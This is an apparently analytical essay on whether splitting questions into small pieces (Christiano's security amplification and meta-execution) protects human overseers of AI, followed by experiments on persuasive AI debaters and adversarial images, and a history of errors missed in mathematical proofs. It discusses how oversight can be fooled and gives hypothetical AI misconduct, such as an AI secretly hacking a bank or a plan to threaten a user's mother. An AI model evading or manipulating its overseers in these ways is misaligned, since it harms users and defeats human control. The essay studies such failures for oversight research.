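Security amplification is Christiano's proposal for building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Suppose every question has a complexity score, which is higher for stranger questions, and only questions that score 50 or more can corrupt a person. Suppose also that splitting a question once produces pieces that score at least 5 points lower. A hostile question that scores 54 then reaches people as pieces that score at most 49, all of which are safe. A question must score at least 55 to corrupt the group, and at least 60 to corrupt a group made of such groups.

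Christiano wants each round to multiply the effort of finding an attack. Ten rounds would make an attack 1,024 times harder to find if each round doubled the effort, but only 11 times harder if each round added the original effort again.

The proposal removes only the weaknesses that come from people, so any that training adds to the AI remain. Christiano also says that it can't by itself protect an overseer from the AI she is training, because each round already needs someone who can check what the new AI has learned. This is a large gap in the reply, because critics worry most about the AI in training.

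### A question that nobody reads whole

Christiano's procedure for splitting inputs is called meta-execution. People work on messages, which contain text and pointers to other messages. A person can open a pointer, pass it on unopened, ask a fresh copy of herself a question, or reply. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* compares pointers to the page-turning arrows on a screen that shows a book one page at a time.

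In one of Christiano's examples, a person fails badly whenever she sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. Suppose a user asks, "Is it true that Ann is not playing solitaire?" The group might handle it like this:

1. The first person sees only "What should we reply to [1]?" She asks a copy what [1] means.
2. That copy has other copies read one word each. The one who reads "not" reports that it reverses a statement. The one who reads "solitaire" reports that it names an activity.
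3. Working from these reports, another copy writes "[1] asks whether [2] lacks the property [3]". Opening [3] shows "is now doing [4]", and [4] points to the copy who read "solitaire".
4. A further copy receives "Is [2] now doing [4]?", passes it to copies who can check Ann's screen, and gets the answer "no".
5. The first person learns that the statement in [1] is true, and replies "yes".

Although nobody has read the dangerous phrase, someone could reconstruct it by writing the statement out in plain words, and an attacker would try to make that happen. Christiano suggests that people vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't force any particular unusual phrase. He would give up on an overseer for whom a phrase as common as "one more" was dangerous.

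The first round of security amplification can split a thousand-word message into sentences, and only a later round has to split the sentences into words. This should avoid the slowness of reading the whole message one word at a time.

### Christiano's five conditions

For the basic argument to work, somebody has to do five things:

1. Define a procedure for splitting questions.
2. Define complexity.
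3. Show that every question above some threshold splits into simpler ones.
4. Show that every question below the threshold is safe.
5. Show that a group behaves well if each member does.

Meta-execution meets the first condition in a weak sense. It specifies what people may do, and Ought notes that pointers and recursion together are enough to carry out any computation. But it doesn't specify which sub-questions to ask, so the overseer can still forget to ask about the attacker who phones the help desk.

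Christiano defines a question's complexity as the logarithm of the number of tries it would take, on average, to get that question if he were repeatedly asked to make one up at random, by any method that isn't malicious. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point of complexity means twice as many tries. "What time is it?" is simple, but a random string of twenty letters is extremely complex despite being short, because it would almost never come up. The proposed defence therefore relies on inputs being ordinary, and shortness matters because there are fewer short questions to worry about. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one.

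His argument for the third condition is that many large questions lead to the same small one. "When did [a] happen?" could be part of asking whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. He assumes that half of his random questions come from taking another random question and picking one of its sub-questions. If each question has N sub-questions, and questions Q<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>2</sub> and so on all lead to the sub-question Q′, then the probability µ of drawing Q′ satisfies

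µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q<sub>1</sub>) + µ(Q<sub>2</sub>) + …) / 2N.

Suppose N is 16. If 100 equally common questions lead to Q′, then Q′ is at least 100/32, or about three, times as common as each of them, so it is simpler. If only ten lead to it, we can be sure only that it is at least about a third as common as each, and it may be more complex than the original question. Roughly, someone who sees the sub-question should have no better than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original.

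This defence conflicts with the need for context. A person can't tell whether "The new drug halved deaths" is misleading without the trial's figures, but she could identify the trial from them. Context that lets her answer a question without seeing the larger task also tends to reveal where the question came from.

Whole arguments are another hard case. A person can evaluate an argument step by step and then look at a summary of her evaluation to see whether she should have been convinced. Christiano worried about an argument that passes this test, whose summary also passes, and so on without end. He couldn't think of a plausible false argument like that, and he wasn't certain that being convinced by one would count as a failure. The ten papers that rely on one mistaken theory come fairly close, though, because each step and every summary looks sound to people who believe the theory.

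### Is everything below the threshold safe?

For the fourth condition, Christiano proposes searching for attacks. Someone who writes a test question every 30 seconds during a 40-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He guesses that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A small team could then cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He would be surprised if such a search turned up an attack on a careful overseer. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 100 million questions and "pretty unsafe" relying on 10<sup>30</sup>, and doesn't know where between those numbers it becomes unsafe.

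A clean result would be only partly reassuring, because a question that comes up on average once in 100 million tries has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in that many. Testing is impractical at the upper figure, where a machine that tried a billion questions a second would need about 30 trillion years to get through them.

The testers also have to recognise when an attack succeeds. In an earlier exchange about using teams of attackers to test AI systems, Christiano said he would be happy with protection against attackers no smarter than the best AI the available computing power could produce. Dai doubted that testing could provide even that. He said there are bound to be disastrous failures that a human judge can't recognise, and asked how anyone could be sure that an AI with different abilities wouldn't find kinds of weakness the team had never looked for. Christiano replied that he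 had no solution yet, only an approach he found plausible.

### Can well-behaved people form a badly behaved group?

Christiano says one way the fifth condition could fail is that, in a very large group, some ideas and habits spread better than others, and the ones that spread best may serve goals other than the group's. He thought further rounds of amplification would probably deal with this, but he found the matter confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

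People can also assemble something harmful out of innocent questions. Suppose one person asks, "What does the user want?" and answers that the user wants the cheapest flight to Rome. Another takes that answer and asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" The best behaviour by that standard may be to buy a non-refundable ticket with three changes before the user can object. Christiano would have the second person ask what to do *given that this is the group's best guess* about what the user wants, which leaves room for checking with the user first.

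The two questions look almost the same. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, and Dai both followed Christiano's work closely, and both misread his explanation of the problem. Christiano conceded that he had been sloppy. He also said that overseers can't avoid the problem just by being sensible, because they need some understanding of which kinds of question are dangerous. So people who each see only a few words would have to make a judgment that experts found difficult.

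### Seeing a lot or seeing very little

Saunders pointed out that people were using one name for two kinds of overseer. A *high-bandwidth* overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on a question, reads as much of the material as she has time for, and only has to be trying to help. A *low-bandwidth* overseer receives only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else along unread. Saunders worked out roughly what a low-bandwidth overseer could see under Christiano's two figures.

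| Type of input | 100 million possible inputs | 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Even one line of a log file can contain too much information by this standard. An IPv4 address has about 4.3 billion possible values, over forty times the lower limit, so a low-bandwidth overseer couldn't safely read one. She could see "a login from [5] at [6]" and ask whether [5] is on the list of office computers, but she couldn't read the full line and sense that it was suspicious.

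Since a low-bandwidth overseer's inputs form a limited set, developers could record her answer to each one and replace her with the resulting table. By Saunders's test, anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Such overseers could still do some surprising things. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what an image showed. A debater might say that it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then that two lines met at a 60-degree angle, and so on until the dispute was about a single pixel, which the judge could look at. He thought the honest side could win quite easily.

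But with a low-bandwidth overseer, much of the hard thinking has to happen before training begins. Saunders says people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from that. With a high-bandwidth overseer, the AI instead learns to reason from a person who brings common sense and an understanding of other people. This avoids the early work, but one corrupted copy of the overseer could write something that corrupts the next.

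Saunders warned against counting the advantages of both kinds of overseer at once, and I think the defenders' reply may make this mistake. It combines the idea that a sensible person understands each piece, which describes the high-bandwidth overseer, with the idea that the pieces are too small to manipulate her, which describes the low-bandwidth one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a similar complaint about Christiano's whole approach. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he says that Christiano's answers to one objection seem to make other difficulties worse, and that he can't see any single set of choices that makes the whole scheme work. The amount each person sees is an example, because showing her more makes her more capable but less safe. Some amount may be good enough for both, but nobody has shown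 that one exists.

### Why meta-execution isn't enough

In a note he later added to his proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note.

His later essay *Towards formalizing universality* suggests two possible reasons. The essay is about whether a group of people could understand everything a given computer program can be said to know. Christiano expects people who can receive arbitrarily complex inputs to sometimes behave badly, so he would restrict them to a set of inputs small enough for them to handle reasonably. He adds that this might not be enough, since a team could still behave badly on exotic inputs even if no member ever saw one, which is the fifth condition again.

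The other reason is that some of what a person knows only comes out when she sees a large input, so the restricted group loses that knowledge. Christiano considers judging the group from the standpoint of someone with equally limited knowledge. This would require showing that the standpoint is good enough to rely on, which he acknowledges risks begging the question.

The loss of know-how may also create new attacks, even without an outside attacker. Christiano suggests that a group without a scientist's flashes of insight could compensate by trying a huge number of possible solutions and evaluating each one. Suppose one proposal in 100 million fools the evaluators into giving it top marks. A search through ten billion would turn up about 100 of these, and the group would probably choose one of them. Christiano says the evaluation must therefore itself be secure, and he thinks the main question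 is whether low-bandwidth overseers can carry it out.

### Does the wish to help survive in small pieces?

Christiano wants AI systems to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that they try to help the user and leave the user in control. Dai doubted that this would survive splitting tasks into tiny pieces. The example of the translator who sees only fragments showed that splitting can cut people off from skills they can't explain, and Dai thought that being helpful was such a skill. When he tried to describe how he helps someone, he said that he forms a picture of the person, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for an action that respects the person's values and keeps them in control. He couldn't say how he did most of this. He concluded that an overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without realising it.

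Learning about helpfulness from people outside the tree has the same problem. If the AI shows them large pieces, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, but if it shows them only small pieces, much of their knowledge goes unused.

Dai gave the example of an AI that he asks to make money. It breaks into his bank's computers undetected, because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility, he said, if the AI had kept the break-in secret *because* it knew Dai would stop it. Christiano thought designers could probably prevent that kind of deliberate evasion even in a system that understood people poorly. He hoped to start from a small core of reasoning that never works against the user and gets better at understanding people as it grows. He wasn't optimistic about finding a core that already understood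 them well.

Dai replied that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano called Dai's post a reasonable response to his own published writing on corrigibility. He also thought it was a reasonable but not decisive objection to his latest thinking on how amplification might work.

The clarification makes Christiano's claim easier to believe but less useful for defending the reply. Suppose a user asks an AI to make sure that his mother takes her pills, and somewhere in the tree a person proposes threatening her. The person who approves the plan sees "[7] will probably achieve [8]" and honestly agrees. Nobody has tried to deceive or disempower anyone. To stop the plan, somebody has to ask whether the user would object to [7]. The group can make that question routine, but it still needs people who see enough of the plan and the family to answer it.

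### What would count as evidence

Christiano thought people could test many of these claims without waiting for better AI. He suggested checking whether people who evaluate arguments in pieces do at least as well as people who read them directly, and whether a group can reach decisions without any member encountering a chosen simple idea, even when an adversary writes the inputs. He built a demonstration of meta-execution and spent part of a summer experimenting with it on a programming project. The experience made him more optimistic, but it was only one person's, and nobody was attacking the system.

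In a direct test, attackers would try to persuade two groups to accept a set of assigned false claims. One group would read each message whole, and the other would see it only in pieces. The attackers would need to know which group they faced and have time to adapt, because a message written for ordinary readers may fail when split for reasons that a determined attacker could fix. The groups would also have to judge true claims, since a group that rejects everything is secure but useless. If splitting cut the attackers' success rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, a few hundred attempts on each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Repeating the test with a second layer of splitting would show whether the difficulty of an attack multiplies with each layer.

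No published experiment appears to have tested whether short inputs protect people from manipulation. The closest is Ought's film-review study, which gives a reason for doubt, because several false claims passed when judges overlooked missing evidence. Shortening what a person reads may protect her from a manipulative phrase, but it gives a dishonest writer more opportunities to hide an omission.

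Even a successful test would provide little evidence about the rare inputs that worried Christiano, since a few hundred attempts can't rule out an attack that works once in a million. Interest in running such a test also seems to have faded. A commenter who later searched LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, found a single passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years.

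## How people judge arguments built to persuade them

Researchers have done more to measure how far a persuasive AI can move people who read its whole argument.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

Liu and colleagues based their experiment on four short mysteries with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both spoke three times, first to set the scene, then to argue, and finally to answer the other side. The researchers then had an AI rewrite one side's last two speeches using extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Half the rewritten debates favoured the truthful side and half favoured its opponent.

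Each of 369 people judged one debate, either rewritten or original, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split into about 59 percent for that side. Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant because too few people saw each technique.

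Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. Liu and colleagues first tested the rewritten debates on six language models, and kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the new wording or warned the judge about the trick, which defenders of debate expect an opponent to do. But the AI was only following instructions to use a technique, and an AI trained on human verdicts might discover more effective ones.

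Only about 30 percent of judges could say afterwards which side had used a technique. Those judges had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but judges were asked about it after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The order within each story never changed, so the gap may exist only because two of the four mysteries were easier. Overall, judges were right about half the time, so these puzzles were far harder than leaf questions are supposed to be, and nudges affect undecided people most.

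The study's statistical model implies that a technique multiplies the odds of choosing a side by about 1.4. If that also held for a question that 99 percent of people get right, the error rate would rise from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. A tree of 1,024 such leaf questions would contain about fourteen mistakes instead of ten. Nobody has checked whether the effect is the same for easy questions.

### Debate against a false belief

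In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. They chose ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. About half of the participants held the true belief and half held the false one.

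Participants then chose between two specific statements, one consistent with each belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and will find it more plausible that the government paid for some research and lost interest. Participants chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy took three short turns.

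Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. They became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The debate result is less impressive than it looks. The percentages represent a rise from 38 to 53 right answers out of 92. Because this group started below 50 percent, some of the rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. Tossing a coin for each answer would also give 53 or more right answers about 9 percent of the time. Two other groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent. With all three groups pooled, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 percent. Debate therefore probably helps, but about four in ten people still had the wrong answer afterwards.

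The highest accuracy came from a recalculation in which Carro and colleagues combined people's answers as if small groups had voted, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on the weighting. Discussing the debate as a group brought no additional improvement.

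People who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate were right three times in four, so confidence was somewhat informative. But an AI trained to win could also learn to make people confident, and weighting votes by confidence would then help it. The debaters in this study were not trained to win. Carro and colleagues also point out that the debaters argued for assigned statements, so the results describe typical claims rather than the worst ones an AI could steer a debate towards.

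### When judges expect the AI to be right

An overseer will usually know that the AI she is checking is good at its job. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this knowledge affects people's judgment. They gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and an invented language called Lojban. For each question, the freelancers estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer, did about 20 minutes of online research and then gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75 percent of the questions.

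People who had no further help were right 74 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every answer without reading it. People's confidence in GPT-4's answer grew after their research, though it grew less when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which is weak evidence from a layperson who has spent 20 minutes on a question about surgery.

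Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This resembles splitting a task, but it didn't help. These participants were right 73 percent of the time. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. One participant researched each question, found that the results agreed with the AI, and became more confident in a wrong answer.

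Showing people arguments for both sides may help more. An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports an experiment in which 192 people each discussed four questions with a weaker model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options. They were right more often than the others when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, though, and overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments, 69 percent without them and 75 percent for the model alone.

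Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier success. In 2022 Sam Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. For questions from the MMLU exam, the transcripts show that people sent fewer messages when they ended up right (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise took the model's word. (People may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.)

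A person who answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest can outscore the model without checking any of its answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 60 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest. She gets 40 + 36 = 76 right, while the model alone gets 60. Now suppose a newer model is right on 90 questions, including all 40 that she knows. She scores 90, the same as the model alone, because she copies all ten of its mistakes.

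### Pictures altered to mislead

The experiments that come closest to testing easy questions use photographs. A computer can change the pixels of a picture slightly so that an image-recognition network mistakes a cat for a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people such pictures, each for about a fifteenth of a second. People made more mistakes than when the same pattern of changes was added upside down, so the changes did more than blur the picture. When neither available answer was right, people tended to pick the one the changes were meant to suggest. With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled.

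In a follow-up study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people could look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of one photograph, such as a picture of an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a target, such as a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255, they picked the version altered towards the target 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A neural network did so 85.3 percent of the time. People made few mistakes when asked what a single altered picture showed.

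Larger changes to a picture have a much stronger effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, designed the changes using networks trained to resist such attacks. When people chose from nine animal categories, about 90 percent of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the changes aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time. The results were similar whether people looked for a tenth of a second or almost a full second. However, some of these answers may not be mistakes, because "bird" is a fair description of a dog picture that has been changed until it looks like a bird.

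These results suggest that an easy question isn't automatically safe. They don't show that a short question is unsafe, because even a small photograph contains tens of thousands of pixels, while William Saunders's estimates for security amplification allowed an overseer at most 24.

Developers who want to find such weaknesses might prefer to test AI models, since people are slow and expensive. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, suggest that models may be imperfect substitutes. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of attack-resistant networks gave opposite answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Because one network in each pair always matched the person's choice, the four networks used to make the images were bound to agree with people about half the time. A fairer comparison uses 17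 networks that had no part in making the images, which agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues found a similar mismatch with arguments, since most of the AI judges they tried gained much less from debate than people did.

A network can also learn one person's habits. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that tuning a network to an individual improved its predictions by about 2 percent, and describes images made to influence particular people's answers.

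### What defenders and critics can take from this

Defenders can point out that they never promised in their reply that people would judge whole arguments well. In the detective study, judges who based their explanation on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others who gave an explanation. That fits the idea that people do better with something definite to check, though the physical evidence may have been clearer in the easier mysteries. Defenders can also say that the opponent in that study had no chance to expose the trick.

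A critic would first point out that the attacks were mild. None of the AI systems had been trained to win over human judges, yet people in two of the studies did little better than chance after reading both sides. Judging a step in isolation also removes some of what helps people resist persuasion, such as the rest of the story, which can make a false claim sound odd. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people were still misled after working through research questions that were smaller than the original ones.

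The critic has the better case against using lay people to judge whole arguments on unfamiliar subjects. Both sides are extrapolating about whether small pieces are safer to judge, because none of these studies varied how much of an argument people saw.

### The same trick on a whole argument and on one step

A direct test like the one for security amplification could use detective debates. Researchers would split each side's argument into single inferences, such as "the mud on the carpet was dry, so the visitor came before noon", and write a plain and a manipulative version of each. Some people would judge the whole debate, and others would judge one inference and the facts needed to check it.

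The protection a single step gives people may depend on the technique. The middle column gives estimates from Liu and colleagues, and the last column is a guess.

| Technique | Shift in whole debates | Likely effect on one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra length | 11.1 points | weaker, because a word limit rules most of it out |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | weaker, because the judge has read nothing earlier |
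| Jargon | 7.2 points | similar, because it fits into one sentence |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | mixed, because some are visible only in context |

A careful judge can spot a false choice between two options because it fits into a single step. To notice that a debater has distorted the other side's claim, though, the judge must have read that claim.

The researchers would also need to combine the verdicts on individual steps into a final answer. One flawed step can be enough to lead to a false conclusion, so a realistic test would let an AI choose the step after practising on other judges, and let its opponent reply, as in the formal versions of debate.

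Such a study would need about 2,600 judgments of each kind to distinguish a shift of 8.6 points from a shift half that size, judging by the precision Liu and colleagues got from 369 people. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for a related experiment on how small changes to the input affect oversight schemes with human participants. The institute says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

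## Errors in mathematical proofs checked by human referees

The mistakes that mathematicians have missed in published proofs are a natural test of the defenders' reply, because few kinds of work suit it better than proofs. The author splits the argument into steps and writes them down so that others can check them. Each step should follow from earlier ones by rules that every expert accepts, so a referee (an expert who reviews a paper for a journal) can check it without having a view about the theorem. Recombining the steps is also simple, because the theorem is true if every step is correct and none is missing.

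In real proofs, authors skip steps they consider obvious and rely on earlier papers for much of the rest, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes. Journals don't always expect referees to check every line. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can check every result she needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The history of refereeing therefore shows how well people check steps in practice, but it doesn't show how well they could do so if they checked every one.

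### Two swaps that work only separately

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an eight-page proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. William Story, an editor of the journal that published it, read the proof closely enough to add a note tidying up some details. Eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong.

Kempe leaves out a country with at most five neighbours (every map has one), colours the rest of the map, and then tries to free a colour for the missing country. He starts from, say, a red neighbour, follows the connected patch of red and green countries that contains it, and swaps the two colours throughout the patch. In the hardest case he needs two such swaps, and he gives a sound reason why each is possible. But the first swap may recolour countries that had kept the second patch away from another neighbour, and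 then the second swap no longer frees a colour. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which this happens.

A referee who received the two swaps as separate leaf questions would correctly approve both. To find the error, somebody has to ask whether the second swap still works after the first. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 using Kempe's swaps and a computer that worked through nearly 2,000 cases.

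### The longest proof

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. The part on "quasithin" groups was a manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason never finished or published. Specialists came to know about the gap, but other mathematicians went on using the theorem. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling 1,221 pages.

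A smaller gap came from a mistake in earlier work. The Schur multiplier of the Mathieu group M<sub>22</sub> is a number that determines which larger groups can cover the group. Mathematicians published its value as 3, then as 6, and only in 1979 as 12, which is correct. Because of the earlier error, they overlooked a case of the classification. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied the missing case in 2008.

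Aschbacher wrote in 2004 that, to his knowledge, the work with Smith closed the last gap, so the classification could count as a theorem "for the moment". His caution was justified. In October 2026 the startup Axiom finished translating the whole proof into the proof-checking language Lean. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that a 1986 proof of one key component relied on an assertion that has counterexamples. In *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 attributes that proof to John Walter and names one counterexample, PSL<sub>2</sub>(49), a group with 58,800 elements. The component and the classification are both true, but Axiom needed a new theorem to repair the argument.

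### Voevodsky's own mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal in 2002 and later devoted himself to computer-checked proofs. In a 2014 essay he explained that errors in his own papers had frightened him into it.

One error was in a paper of about 50 pages by Vladimir Voevodsky, which other mathematicians had been studying since 1993. They went through it in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky found the mistake around 2000 while lecturing on the material, as Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

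The other error was in an 18-page paper that Voevodsky published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to its main result in 1998 but couldn't say which step of the proof was wrong, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample. This time the theorem was false, but Voevodsky believed the proof until 2013. The case resembles an obfuscated argument, although nobody meant to deceive anyone, and a judge who insisted on seeing the faulty step would have wrongly accepted the proof for 15 years.

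### What six referees and twelve referees managed

Checking in pieces worked for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993 six referees divided up a manuscript of about 200 pages. Nick Katz, who had the third chapter, emailed Wiles whenever he couldn't follow something, and within about two months one of his questions exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year, and help from Richard Taylor, to get around it.

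In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and ran a seminar on it. They reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but couldn't certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

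MacPherson also explained that the 99 percent came from the referees having checked many local claims, some of which took weeks, and found every one right. This is good evidence that Hales was careful, but weak evidence that no step was wrong. If a proof makes 1,000 claims, one of them false, and referees check 200 at random, they have an 80 percent chance of missing the false one.

Hales then organised a formal proof, which a team of 22 finished in 2014. The long revision revealed mistakes in the original text, but none overturned the theorem.

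| Proof | Length | Who had checked it | How long the fault stood | Kind of fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kempe, four colours | 8 pages | the journal | 1879–1890 | two steps that fail in combination |
| Classification, quasithin part | about 800 manuscript pages | no journal | 1983–2004 | missing part |
| Classification, M<sub>22</sub> case | one case in about 15,000 pages | specialists | 1983–2008 | wrong result from earlier work |
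| Classification, 1986 component | part of the same 15,000 pages | specialists | 1986–2026 | false assertion |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky | 18 pages | the journal | 1991–2013 | false theorem, faulty step unclear for years |
| Voevodsky's lemma | about 50 pages | seminars and users | 1993 to about 2000 | false lemma |
| Wiles, Fermat | about 200 pages | six referees | about two months, before publication | failed step |
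| Hales, Kepler | about 250 pages and 3 gigabytes | twelve referees | not applicable | no fatal fault |

### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of published proofs and had experts check every line. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in the 1990s that, going by anecdotal evidence, as many as a third of papers in mathematical journals contain mistakes, including false theorems. His remedy, which is close to the defenders' reply, was to split each step of a proof into numbered sub-steps, and split those again, until every piece is obvious.

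Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. If "a few dozen" means about 40, at least one paper in eight contained a mistake, since the AI may have missed some. But this was one mathematician's informal check of papers he found interesting.

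Axiom's project covered far more pages. Quanta Magazine reports 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 papers, while Axiom in its announcement counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, excluding misprints and other small slips. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, mentions 715 papers and books in one place and 139 source works in another. The 47 papers are therefore 7 percent or 34 percent of the total, depending on which figure is the right comparison.

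Other formalization projects found similar problems. While translating material needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, Antoine Chambert-Loir discovered an error in a 60-year-old proof, which mathematicians quickly repaired, according to a news summary quoted by Wheeler. The Chinese team behind *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for translating the group theory literature, found conflicting definitions in two classic texts, along with wrong signs and subscripts. 韩 (2026) points out in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that human readers often correct such slips without noticing.

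The theorems usually survive the errors in their proofs. Among the main results in the table, only Kapranov and Voevodsky's turned out to be false. These are famous cases, though, and mathematicians work hard to repair theorems they need. A wrong theorem in a paper few people read may never get that attention. Castillo-Ramirez says that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, so only specialists hear about them.

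### Why mathematicians still trust the literature

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as they explain it to one another, simplify it, generalise it, find analogies in other fields and use it to prove new results, and that the written proof is not what convinces them. If the theorem is false, some consequence will probably look wrong eventually.

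"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. There was no progress until a third group reached the American result by a different proof.

If mathematicians judge a proof mostly by things other than its written steps, an overseer who sees only a single inference lacks most of what they rely on. She can't notice that the conclusion conflicts with a related result. Many theorems have survived even though their proofs were broken, which suggests that mathematicians often had good reasons besides the written steps for believing them.

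Yet despite all that use and discussion, the error in Voevodsky's lemma went unnoticed for about seven years and the one in the 1986 assertion for 40. They came to light because Deligne's notes and Axiom's translation required going through every step. This history supports step-by-step checking but casts doubt on whether people will keep it up, since checkers start to skim when most steps are correct and the author is reputable.

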